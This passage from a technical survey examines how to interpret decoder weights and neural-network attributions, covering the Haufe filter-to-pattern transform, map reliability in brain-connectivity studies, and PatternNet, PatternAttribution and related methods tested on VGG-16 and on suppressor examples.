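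The two simulations are compatible because they treated disturbances differently. Haufe and colleagues added a strong distractor. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda added none and relied on whatever disturbances the channels shared in one patient's resting brain. They acknowledge that they did not vary the correlations between channels, although the need for cancelling depends on them. They also say it is hard to know which of their settings a real dataset resembles. SVM weights matched the signal best when it was strong and spread over many channels, which they estimate is unusual in ECoG. MKL did best with strong signals on few channels, which is closer to the usual case.

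When the signal was strong, testing one channel at a time also flagged some channels that contained no signal, even after a correction for multiple testing. This is a problem because researchers often treat the results of such tests as the truth against which to judge a weight map. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not compute patterns, so their results don't show whether the Haufe transform would have improved on the weights.

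### Do two groups of people give the same map?

When a decoder predicts something like intelligence, nobody knows the true map, but researchers can check whether decoders trained on different people produce the same map. Tian and Zalesky (2021), in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, did this for healthy young adults. *Functional connectivity* is the correlation over time between the activity of two brain regions, and they used 376 regions, which gave 70,500 connections per person. They drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves, trained a decoder of cognitive performance on each half, and compared the two sets of weights. They repeated this 100 times.

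Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023) suspected that the samples had been too small. In *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, they ran a similar analysis on 5,260 children and 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. Both studies measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the averages for kernel ridge regression, a ridge-penalized decoder that both studies used.

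| Sample and target | People per half | Raw weights | Haufe-transformed weights | One connection at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, cognition | 200 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.39 | below 0.4 |
| Children, cognition | about 2,630 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Children, personality | about 2,630 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Children, mental health | about 2,630 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Raw weights were unreliable even with thousands of children. In Chen and colleagues' data, transformed weights from 200 children per half were more reliable than raw weights from 2,630. Noisy connectivity measurements explain only part of this, because reliability also depended on what was being predicted. When Tian and Zalesky used the same connections to predict people's sex, ridge weights had a reliability of 0.34 before the transform and 0.53 after it. The corresponding values for cognition were 0.11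 to 0.15 before and 0.18 to 0.36 after.

Earlier studies had reported much more stable weights, often because they compared decoders trained on overlapping groups. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. Tian and Zalesky found reliabilities above 0.98 when they compared weights this way, but the weights from the same kind of decoder agreed poorly between separate groups. Re-running an analysis can also change the map. *Predicting Parkinson's disease trajectory using clinical and functional MRI features*, which reproduced an earlier study, found relatively little overlap between the two analyses' important imaging features.

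The Haufe transform does better on these figures, but a reliable map can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of a map equals its variance from sample to sample plus the squared difference between the average map and the true one. Reliability concerns only the variance.

Transforming filters into patterns may increase reliability partly through the covariance matrix, regardless of what the decoder has learned. Suppose two channels rise and fall together, with variance 10 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Their covariance matrix then has rows (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5). If one half of the sample gives the filter (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1), the filters have a cosine similarity of 0. But their patterns are proportional to (5.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 5.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. This agreement comes entirely from the covariance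 matrix and would be just as high if neither decoder had learned anything. If the second filter were (0, −1), the similarity between the patterns would be −0.98.

This could also explain why the transform raised average reliability but made reliability much more variable, which Tian and Zalesky regard as a drawback. For ridge regression on fluid intelligence, average reliability rose from 0.11 (standard deviation 0.04) to 0.18 (standard deviation 0.25).

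The comparison with single connections points the same way. Without a penalty, a decoder with far more connections than people can reproduce its training scores exactly, and its pattern is then just the covariance of each connection with the score. If a penalized decoder's pattern is more reliable than that, the penalty must be responsible. A ridge penalty makes the predictions follow the directions in which the data vary most, and these tend to be similar in any large sample. (In Chen and colleagues' comparison, units may also play a part, because their single-connection map used t-statistics instead of covariances.)

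A smoother map may still be closer to the truth than a noisy one. Chen and colleagues also found that behaviours that were easier to predict had more reliable patterns, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 36 measures, so the reliability is unlikely to come from the covariance matrix alone. But we can't determine from the reliability figures how much of it comes from the matrix.

### What the decoder's output contains

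A decoder that extracts the signal badly can give a pattern with false entries at distractor channels, as happened with the strong ridge penalty in the two-sensor example. This is a serious concern for the personality measures, because Chen and colleagues' predictions had an average correlation of 0.07 with the children's actual scores, or about half a percent of shared variance. The pattern's reliability was 0.57, so it is a fairly stable map of a prediction that is only very weakly related to measured personality. For cognition, the correlation was higher but still modest, at 0.16 with the same decoder and 0.25 with ordinary ridge regression.

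Even a perfect decoder's pattern includes processes that merely accompany the target, like attention in the earlier stimulus example. If people with lower test scores also move more in the scanner, the pattern will include connections sensitive to movement. Tian and Zalesky tried to prevent this by removing the statistical effects of age, sex and head movement from the cognitive scores before training, but analysts can do this only for influences they have measured.

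Some descriptions of the transform are more confident than these limits allow. PennLINC, a neuroimaging laboratory, tells its members that inverting the model is needed for "a correct" interpretation. Raw weights do need this step, but the wording could suggest that the inverted weights are correct in every sense. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025), which applies the transform to a model of bone strength, more carefully defines the pattern as covariance with a model's prediction and adds that this is not a causal effect.

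### When a map supports a causal claim

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal claims such models support. They call a brain feature relevant in an encoding model if it varies by itself with the experimental condition, and relevant in a decoding model if it still helps to predict the condition once all the other features are known.

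The clearest rule applies to experiments in which the researcher presents a stimulus at random and then records the brain. If a feature depends on the stimulus, then either the stimulus affects the feature, the feature affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Randomization rules out the last two. A feature is therefore relevant in the encoding model exactly when it is an effect of the stimulus.

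Two causal graphs show that no such rule holds for decoding models. In both, S is the stimulus, X1 and X2 are brain features, and each arrow points from cause to effect.

| Causal graph | Is X2 an effect of S? | X2 in the encoding model | X2 in the decoding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S → X1 ← X2 | No | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| S → X1 → X2 | Yes | Relevant | Irrelevant |

The first graph shows the heartbeat example, where X2 is the sensor that records only the disturbance. In the second graph, the stimulus changes X1, which changes X2. Once X1 is known, X2 adds no information about the stimulus, so the decoder does not need it.

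The rules assume that the analyst has correctly identified every dependence and independence, which is hard with limited data. They also assume that no two causal paths cancel each other exactly, since that would make a real effect of the stimulus look irrelevant.

Using both models together reveals more than either does alone. If a feature is relevant for encoding but irrelevant for decoding, as X2 is in the second graph, the stimulus can affect it only through other recorded features. Weichwald and colleagues applied this rule to EEG recordings of people told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They found evidence that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the motor areas, the visual areas, or both, while areas such as the precuneus responded only through other cortical processes. An effect that appears direct in this analysis could still pass through a step that the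 researchers did not record.

With a well-fitted least-squares decoder, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, so it can be read like a linear encoding model. If the target is a randomized stimulus, non-zero entries mark the stimulus's effects, apart from sampling error. This causal interpretation does not apply to the connectivity maps, because nobody can randomize a person's intelligence or personality. A connection in those maps might influence test performance, reflect years of practice, or share a cause with test performance. The causal interpretation also does not apply when a decoder predicts a movement from earlier brain activity, because researchers cannot set the movement at random.

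### Interpreting accuracy instead

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, recommend the simpler approach of interpreting a model's accuracy and not its weights. One reason is noise cancellation. Another is that if two voxels contain the same signal, a decoder with an L1 penalty may arbitrarily pick one and give the other a weight of zero. They also note that neuroscience still lacks proper methods for testing hypotheses about weights.

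Their objection also applies to encoding models. Weichwald and colleagues' rules, which may make these models seem safer, concern one feature's dependence on one condition. Many encoding models predict each voxel from hundreds or thousands of stimulus properties, and the weights of correlated properties are hard to interpret even though the model runs from stimulus to brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a voxel that responds only to faces. A model might explain its activity with descriptors unrelated to faces if together they capture the contexts in which faces tend to appear.

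Accuracy on new data avoids these problems because it does not attribute the prediction to individual inputs. If a decoder trained on data from only one brain region predicts the stimulus better than chance, that region contains information about the stimulus. Researchers can make a map by repeating the test region by region or using a searchlight, but the map has less spatial detail.

The conclusion also depends on which new data the researchers use. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder could tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog even with recordings from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different activity there. To show that a region distinguishes cats from dogs in general, the decoder has to succeed with animals it was not trained on. Even then, the rest of the brain may not use the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend testing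 this by changing the neural activity experimentally and seeing whether behaviour changes too.

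## PatternNet and PatternAttribution on an image classifier

A linear brain decoder has one filter per output, so a single covariance calculation turns the filter into a pattern, but an image classifier has millions of weights in many layers. Each *neuron* in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Most neurons then apply a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Kindermans and colleagues (2018) treated every neuron as a small linear model with its own filter, signal and distractor. They estimated a pattern for each neuron and used the patterns to trace a network's output back to the image.

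### Linear models as a test

Kindermans and colleagues required an explanation method to be right for a linear model, because that is the simplest neural network. If a method fails this test, we have little reason to trust the pictures it produces for a network with millions of weights, though passing doesn't show that it works on deep networks.

A method's correct output depends on whether it should show the signal, the attribution, or the function that the network computes, as the gradient does. Kindermans and colleagues found that the common methods fail to show the signal or the attribution correctly even in the two-sensor heartbeat example, where the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

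DeConvNet and Guided Backprop are meant to show the signal. Both work backwards through the network like the gradient calculation, but they treat the ReLUs differently. In the gradient calculation, a ReLU that output zero on the way forward blocks everything on the way back. DeConvNet drops this rule and instead sets negative values to zero on the way back, while Guided Backprop does both. A linear model has no ReLUs, so both methods return the gradient, (1, −1), which has a large value at the sensor that contains no signal.

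Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to give the attribution. It starts with the output and works backward layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what each added to the neuron's sum. In networks with ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), basic LRP is equivalent to gradient times input, so it leaves the heartbeat in both sensors' scores.

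### Scoring what an estimator discards

A *signal estimator* S takes a neuron's input x and returns an estimate of the signal in it. The remainder, x − S(x), is the estimated distractor. For a neuron with output y = wᵀx, the signal should produce all of y, so the distractor should contribute zero.

These two conditions are too weak to identify the signal. For almost any direction u, scaled so that wᵀu = 1, the estimator S(x) = u·y satisfies both. In the two-sensor example, the estimator with u = (0, −1) satisfies them, although it places the entire signal at the sensor that has none.

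Kindermans and colleagues therefore also required that the discarded part contain no information about the output. Their quality measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − S(x)))

Here v is the set of weights that best predicts the neuron's output from the discarded part. Then ρ is 1 if that prediction has no correlation with the output, and 0 if the discarded part contains a complete copy of the output.

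The table shows the results of four estimators on the readings (2.5, 2), where y is 0.5 and the heartbeat e is 2. The attribution is the filter times the estimated signal, element by element. ρ is calculated assuming that y and e have equal variance.

| Estimator | S(x) | Estimated signal | Attribution | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary direction u = (0, −1) | u·y | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.29 |
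| Filter | w·y / wᵀw | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Linear pattern | a·y | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Identity | x | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) | nothing discarded |

All four attributions add up to the correct output of 0.5, so a correct total is not evidence that a method is right. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop implicitly use the filter estimator, which leaves a remainder of y/2 + e at both sensors. This remainder still correlates with y at 0.45. Basic LRP implicitly uses the identity estimator, which treats the whole input as signal.

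The linear pattern comes from maximizing ρ. No v can predict the output if the discarded part has zero covariance with y at every input, which means that

cov(x, y) = cov(S(x), y)

If the signal is proportional to the output, S(x) = a·y, the solution is a = cov(x, y)/var(y), which is the Haufe transform for one output.

The identity estimator also satisfies this equation, since it makes the two sides identical. It discards nothing, leaving no residual from which to predict the output, even though its "signal" includes the whole heartbeat. The assumption that the signal is proportional to y rules this estimator out, but ρ does not. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that the equation has several solutions, and they did not include the identity estimator when they compared values of ρ.

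### Separate patterns for active and silent neurons

A ReLU neuron passes on nothing when its weighted sum is negative. Its weights therefore only need to cancel the distractor for inputs that make the neuron active, and a pattern averaged over all inputs may not describe those inputs well. Kindermans and colleagues proposed an estimator with two patterns: S(x) = a₊·y if y is positive, and a₋·y otherwise. They split the covariance of x and y into a share from active inputs and a share from silent ones, and required the estimator to match each share separately. The result for active inputs is

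a₊ = (E₊[x·y] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (wᵀE₊[x·y] − wᵀE₊[x]·E[y])

where E₊ is the average over inputs with positive y, and E is the average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that wᵀa₊ = 1. The formula for a₋ is analogous.

According to Kindermans and colleagues, this estimator also solves the two-sensor example. It does if the heartbeat averages zero, but their version of the example allows other averages, and for those the formula goes wrong. Suppose y is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the heartbeat has the average m. Then E[y] = 0, and over the active inputs y averages 1/2 and y² averages 1/3. The numerator is (1/3 + m/2, m/2) and the denominator is 1/3, so

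a₊ = (1 + 1.5m, 1.5m)

With m = 1 this is (2.5, 1.5), which has a large false entry at sensor 2. The silent inputs give the opposite error, a₋ = (1 − 1.5m, −1.5m). The two errors cancel in the total covariance, so ρ is still 1 and does not reveal them.

The error arises because the formula combines an average over active inputs, E₊[x], with an average over all inputs, E[y]. Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] turns the numerator into the ordinary covariance among active inputs, and the pattern is then (1, 0) for any m. The difference could matter in deep networks, because a layer after a ReLU layer receives no negative inputs, so its average inputs are generally not zero.

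### The backward pass

To compute a gradient map, a program starts with the value 1 at the output for the chosen class and works backwards. At each layer, it multiplies every active neuron's value by that neuron's weights w and adds up the results for each input. *PatternNet* does the same with a₊ in place of w, and the result is a colour image that estimates the signal. *PatternAttribution* uses w times a₊, element by element, and starts from the output's actual value to produce a heat map of contributions. Because wᵀa₊ = 1, each neuron's score is divided among its inputs without changing the total. Once the patterns have been estimated, both methods are as fast as computing a gradient.

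The two methods differ when the model subtracts an input that contains signal. Suppose the sensors record 2y + e and y + e. The filter is again (1, −1), but the pattern is (2, 1). PatternNet gives (2y, y), the signal at each sensor. PatternAttribution gives (2y, −y), because the model subtracts sensor 2's share of the signal.

Both methods are right for a single linear neuron, but this guarantee does not extend to several linear layers. Take the original two sensors and a network whose first layer computes

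h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x2

and whose second layer outputs h1 − 2·h2. The network computes x1 − x2 = y, exactly as before, so the correct pattern is still (1, 0). In the second layer, the pattern is also (1, 0), because h1 = y + 2e covaries with y and h2 = e does not. All of the output therefore goes back to h1. If y and e have equal variance, the pattern of h1 is (0.6, 0.4), because both sensors covary with y + 2e. PatternNet and PatternAttribution both end up with (0.6y, 0.4y), and sensor 2 gets 40% of the credit.

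The pattern of h1 is correct for h1 alone, because the heartbeat is part of what h1 computes and only the next layer removes it. A neuron's signal can include a disturbance that the network cancels later, and a method that treats neurons one at a time can't account for this. The full Haufe transform for the first layer would give the right answer, because its factor Cov(s)⁻¹ separates outputs that vary together. Kindermans and colleagues describe their explanations as a superposition of single-neuron explanations, which leaves that factor out.

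### The experiments with VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues used VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from a small area of the previous layer, while each neuron in a dense layer receives all of the previous layer's outputs. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which they cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. They estimated the patterns on the first half of the training images and fitted the weights v for ρ on the second half. They then took all their measurements on the 50,000 official validation images. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors.

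Kindermans et al. used ρ to test the estimators for individual neurons, and tested the heat maps for the whole network by removing parts of the image. They divided each image into patches of 9 × 9 pixels and ranked the patches by total attribution. Starting with the highest-ranked patch, they replaced up to 100 patches, or about 16% of the image, one at a time with each patch's average colour. They recorded how quickly the network lost confidence in its original prediction, and a faster loss counts as a better heat map.

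| Estimator | ρ for individual neurons | Loss of confidence as patches disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Random (directions for ρ, patch order for removal) | almost zero | slowest |
| Linear pattern | far above the weights, but weaker in the dense layers | second slowest |
| Filter | some success in the first layer, little better than random in higher layers | slightly slower than identity |
| Identity | not compared | second fastest |
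| Two patterns, a₊ and a₋ | far above the weights, and best in the dense layers | fastest by a large margin |

The linear pattern did surprisingly poorly in the patch test. Its ρ was about as good as the two-pattern estimator's in all but one of the convolutional layers, and well above the filter's in all of them. Yet the filter, and even the identity estimator, gave better heat maps. A high ρ for individual neurons therefore does not guarantee a good map of the network. The two pattern estimators differed mainly in the three dense layers, so the problem may have started there. A test using a₊ only in the dense layers would help settle this.

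The patch test is less closely tied to the method than ρ is, but images with blank patches differ from the photographs on which the network was trained, and removing an input can itself give credit to suppressors. The test also covered only the attribution heat maps. Kindermans and colleagues judged the PatternNet images by eye, noting that these came close to the original photograph without the extra ReLU steps of DeConvNet and Guided Backprop. Closeness to the photograph is weak evidence, because the identity estimator reproduces the photograph perfectly but, as they acknowledge, gives no information about how the network operates.

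### What the gap between weights and patterns shows

Kindermans and colleagues inferred from the higher ρ of the patterns that VGG-16 works largely in a "distractor regime", in which the weights mainly cancel structured disturbances, but the measurements support only a weaker conclusion.

The patterns were bound to score well on ρ because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from it. On the images used to estimate it, the linear pattern leaves exactly zero covariance between the discarded part and the output. (The correlation that remained in the dense layers presumably reflects differences between the sets of images or how they computed ρ.) The filter leaves zero covariance only if it is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the neuron's inputs. Almost any other filter, including one made of random numbers, will score worse than the pattern. Testing on new images shows that the estimated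 patterns generalize, but it does not show what the weights are for.

A filter and its pattern differ only when the inputs are correlated or have unequal variances, and correlated inputs can all be informative. Suppose again that sensor 1 records y and sensor 2 records y + e. The filter (1, 0) uses only sensor 1 and cancels nothing. The filter estimator discards (0, y + e), which has a correlation of 0.71 with the output if y and e have equal variance, so ρ is 0.29. In the heartbeat example, ρ is higher, at 0.55, even though the filter's second weight exists only to cancel a disturbance. An image network has many redundant inputs like sensor 2. For example, neurons that respond to a cat's ears tend to be active together with neurons that respond to its whiskers, so a later neuron that takes input only from the ear neurons will have a pattern that includes the whiskers.

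Even when a neuron cancels part of its input, that part may be relevant to the classification. For example, a neuron that separates dogs from cats may subtract cat features, which are a distractor only with respect to that neuron's output. To show that VGG-16 mostly cancels noise, researchers would have to find structured variation that leaves the neurons' outputs unchanged and check that it is unrelated to the classes.

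The experiment undermines the use of DeConvNet and Guided Backprop to visualize the signal. Both assume that a neuron's signal varies along its weights, but in the higher layers of VGG-16 the weights were hardly better than random directions at capturing it.

### Do the maps depend on the later layers?

The last layers of a classifier determine which class it chooses, so a map that explains the choice should change when those layers change. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested this in *When Explanations Lie* for PatternAttribution and other methods that modify the backward pass. They used two large networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small network, with 200 validation images.

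In one test, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a randomly chosen class. In another, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and compared the maps before and after. Both tests measured image similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. One group of methods produced nearly identical maps for different classes (SSIM very close to 1), and its maps stayed similar even when convolutional layers had random weights. For the other group, the SSIM between classes was between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues report that PatternAttribution's maps, like those of Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP, were independent of the later layers' weights. In one example, randomizing the last layer only reversed the sign of the PatternAttribution map.

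A third test traced where the information disappears. Sixt and colleagues replaced the values at the final layer with two different sets of random numbers and sent both back through the network. They measured the cosine similarity of the two results at each layer, for five random starts per image. For PatternNet and PatternAttribution, it rose to at least 0.99 on the way to the image, so two unrelated starting points produced almost the same map. PatternNet was among the fastest to converge, while PatternAttribution converged more slowly but still exponentially. The ordinary gradient and DeepLIFT did not converge. DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other.

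The backward pass multiplies the starting vector by one matrix per layer. If the product of these matrices has rank 1, every starting vector gives the same map up to a scalar factor, and rescaling the map for display removes the magnitude of that factor.

For PatternNet, the covariance matrix helps to explain why this happens. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by a covariance matrix turns it towards the direction in which the data vary most. A pattern is proportional to Cov(x)·w, so it is like the first step of that process. The brain data section showed this effect, with two perpendicular filters whose patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.98. In VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the largest singular value of the matrix of patterns was more than six times the second largest in almost every layer, so the patterns in each of those layers largely share one direction.

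They derived this from a formula for a₊ that uses E₊[y], whereas Kindermans and colleagues use E[y]. Using E[y] adds a multiple of the average active input to the covariance. In layers that receive no negative inputs, the added term has no negative entries and is probably similar for many neurons, which would make the patterns even more alike.

Sixt and colleagues remark that convergence might even be desirable for PatternNet if the shared direction is that of the signal. This would make sense for a network that detects only one thing, but a classifier with many classes should have different signals for different classes.

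For PatternAttribution, they could not prove that the matrix product must converge, and their supporting measurements come from a single set of patterns. They did prove convergence for matrices without negative entries, apart from some special cases. PatternAttribution comes close to this condition when a neuron's inputs are uncorrelated, because each entry of w times a is then proportional to the squared weight times the input's variance and cannot be negative. Negative entries appear only where the filter and the pattern have opposite signs. If those entries are few or small, PatternAttribution should behave much like the methods covered by the proof.

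PatternAttribution's success in the patch test is compatible with these results. That test used only the map for the predicted class. Sixt and colleagues note that ImageNet pictures contain objects of only one class, so a map that highlights the object regardless of class can do well. Such a map may help locate the object, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

Newer work still treats this as an open problem with modified backpropagation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps these methods produce represent the input information used in a decision rather than scores of the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists failing this kind of randomization test as the typical failure of modified backpropagation and gives Guided Backprop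 as an example.

### The Taylor derivation

PatternAttribution is also justified by *deep Taylor decomposition*, a theory that assigns scores by comparing an input with a nearby *root point* x₀, usually one where the neuron's output is zero. For an active neuron, the output is then wᵀ(x − x₀), and each input's score is its weight times its difference from the root point. Many points have zero output, so the scores depend on which one is chosen. This choice also determines which part of the input is treated as distractor. PatternAttribution uses x₀ = x − a₊·y, so that x − x₀ is the estimated signal.

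*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) found that the theory provides little support for any particular choice of root points. If the root points stay fixed under small changes of the input, the decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point, which is essentially gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, the scores also depend on how the root points move. The theory does not restrict this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation. PatternAttribution is an example of the second case because its root point depends on x and y.

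The theory also requires the root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, a region where the network's gradient is constant. Sixt and Landgraf checked four standard rules for choosing root points on a small untrained network with 1,000 random inputs. All four broke the requirement for some inputs. Under one rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input. They did not test PatternAttribution's learned root points.

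This criticism doesn't show that PatternAttribution's maps are wrong. The method's patterns come from data, so a user cannot adjust them to get a preferred explanation. But the Taylor theory would justify different patterns just as well, so the argument for these has to be based on the covariance condition and on experiments.

Sixt and Landgraf also examined an LRP rule that had done very well at highlighting the right object in pictures of simple shapes, each paired with a question. They trained a network to answer the questions and compared 1,000 maps. The maps for the correct answer highlighted the right object, but the maps for a wrong answer looked the same. A benchmark that scores only where a map highlights would not detect this fault.

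### Flat outputs and Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients

PatternAttribution gives every input a score of zero when the relevant ReLUs are silent, even if the output is not zero. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, demonstrated this with a network that computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − z)

The network receives two inputs, z + e and e, as in the heartbeat example. Its output rises with z until z = 1 and then stays at 1. On the flat part the ReLU outputs zero, so PatternAttribution gives both inputs zero, although the network's output is 1 only because z is at least 1.

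*Integrated Gradients* avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the input. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The line crosses the sloping part of the function, so the first input gets a score. But the second input also gets one, although it contains only the disturbance. Schwarzenberg and Castle combined the methods by averaging PatternAttribution's modified gradients along the same line. In their example, the combined method gives the first input a score on the flat part and the second almost none.

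Unlike PatternAttribution, however, the combination lets the heartbeat affect the scores of a linear model. As they show, the combined score for such a model is the pattern times the Integrated Gradients score. For the readings (2.5, 2) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, −2), so the combined method gives (2.5, 0). The correct attribution is (0.5, 0). If the heartbeat changes from 2 to −2, the combined score becomes (−1.5, 0), although y has not changed. The combination removes the false score at sensor 2, but the heartbeat still dominates the score at sensor 1. The combined method therefore fails the standard that Kindermans and colleagues set for linear models.

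Schwarzenberg and Castle also repeated the patch test with VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images, and their method beat all nine methods they compared it with. They caution that some methods have settings that affect the result, that researchers dispute the patch test, and that nobody had yet checked how their method responds to randomized weights.

Their results for PatternAttribution are less favorable than the original ones. It did better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but only about as well as Guided Backprop and several methods that average gradients. Guided Backprop, one of the methods PatternAttribution was supposed to improve on, gives the wrong answer for a linear model. PatternAttribution's correctness for linear models therefore gave it no visible advantage over Guided Backprop in this test.

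### Patterns for the whole network

Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021) applied PatternNet and PatternAttribution to brain recordings, where the pattern approach began. Their paper, *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, compared both with other methods on a network that guessed which facial emotion a person was viewing. They evaluated the maps by removing the highest-ranked features and retraining the network, which avoids testing it on a kind of input it has never seen. They also whitened each recording before training, which normally makes channels uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. To the extent that whitening succeeds, a neuron that combines channels at a single moment has a pattern that points the same way as its filter, so converting the filter to a pattern makes less difference.

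Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses on image tasks with non-linear suppressors. Their alternative, PatternLocal, first approximates the whole network near one input by a linear model, using any of several existing methods. It then computes the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output over real data from around that input, giving closer examples more weight. Because PatternLocal does not compute a pattern for each neuron, it avoids the difficulty with multiplying patterns across layers, but it requires enough data near the input.

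The PatternLocal paper illustrates its method with three inputs, s1 + d, s2 − d and d, where the class is the sign of s1·s2. The third input is useful only for removing d from the other two. The best classifier's gradient with respect to this input is generally non-zero, but the input's PatternLocal score is zero.

Their calculation uses the covariances of the full data for the neighbourhood as well, however, and selecting nearby examples changes covariances. The two-sensor model shows how much. Let y and e be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the weight of each example fall off as a Gaussian with variance h² around the chosen input. The local pattern is then proportional to

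(1, −1/(1 + h²))

For a very wide neighbourhood this is (1, 0), the correct pattern. At h = 1 it is (1, −0.5), and as the neighbourhood shrinks it approaches (1, −1), the filter. A narrow neighbourhood brings back the false entry at sensor 2, but in a non-linear problem a wide one can mix regions where different features matter. Gjølbye and colleagues chose their method's settings on separate validation images, so its success on real tasks depends partly on whether some width avoids both problems well enough.

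## A two-feature classifier on which attribution methods can be solved exactly

In the heartbeat example, gradient times input gives a large score to a sensor that records only a disturbance. Wilming and colleagues examined about a dozen other explanation methods on a slightly more realistic version of the problem. This version has only two features and Gaussian noise, so the results for most methods can be written as formulas without running experiments.

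The features are

x1 = z + n1
x2 = n2

where the class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The noise terms n1 and n2 have standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c, and both are independent of the class. Feature 2 is therefore a suppressor.

The best weights are again proportional to the inverse noise covariance times the pattern (1, 0), which gives

(1, −c·s1/s2)

Wilming and colleagues illustrate the problem with c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5. Then s1/s2 is 1.265 and the weights are (1, −1.012), so the suppressor gets the slightly larger one. (They scale the weights to length 1, which multiplies both by 0.703. The numbers below keep the first weight at 1.)

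The output of this classifier is z + n1 − 1.012·n2. Subtracting feature 2 cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and the error rate from 13% to 3%. The remaining noise is independent of n2, so the output is statistically independent of feature 2, even though the classifier gives that feature its largest weight.

Whether the suppressor, feature 2, has the larger weight depends on the features' units. Rescaling both features to a standard deviation of 1 changes the weights to 1.34 and −0.72. Feature 2's weight is still more than half the size of feature 1's, even though only feature 1 depends on the class.

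### What each method gives the suppressor

A member of class +1 has the input (0.5, −0.5) when both noise terms are −0.5. The classifier outputs 0.5 + 0.506 = 1.006 and assigns the correct class.

*LIME* explains a prediction by sampling points around the input, running the model on them and fitting a linear model to the outputs. Because this classifier is linear, LIME recovers weights proportional to the classifier's, so it gives feature 2 the same relative weight as the gradient does.

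A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives feature j its weight times its distance from the baseline b:

w_j·(x_j − b_j)

With a baseline of zero, the scores are 0.5 and 0.506. Wilming and colleagues instead give a formula with differences of squared inputs, which doesn't fit a linear model because the scores must add up to the change in output between baseline and input. That change is 1.006 here, while the squared version adds up to roughly zero. Their conclusion that the suppressor gets credit is still correct, except when x2 equals its baseline.

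*SHAP* is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the resulting change in the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. To compute an expected output, the analyst has to choose a distribution for the features that are not yet known. *Marginal* SHAP draws them from their overall distribution, ignoring the known features, while *conditional* SHAP draws them from their distribution given the known features.

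For a linear model, marginal SHAP gives feature j a score of w_j times the difference between x_j and its average. The averages here are zero, so the scores match those from Integrated Gradients.

In conditional SHAP, the credit x2 receives depends on the order in which the features become known. If x2 becomes known first, the expected output stays at zero, because the expected value of x1 shifts by exactly the amount that the classifier subtracts, so x2 receives no credit. If x1 = 0.5 is known first, the expected value of x2 is about −0.03 and the expected output is 0.535. Learning that x2 is −0.5 then raises the output to 1.006, which gives x2 a credit of 0.471. Its average credit over both orders is 0.24.

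A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. The shortest way to the decision boundary runs along the weights, so it changes both features, here by about 0.5 each. (The point that Wilming and colleagues print for this case is not on the boundary, but the projection onto it is easy to work out.)

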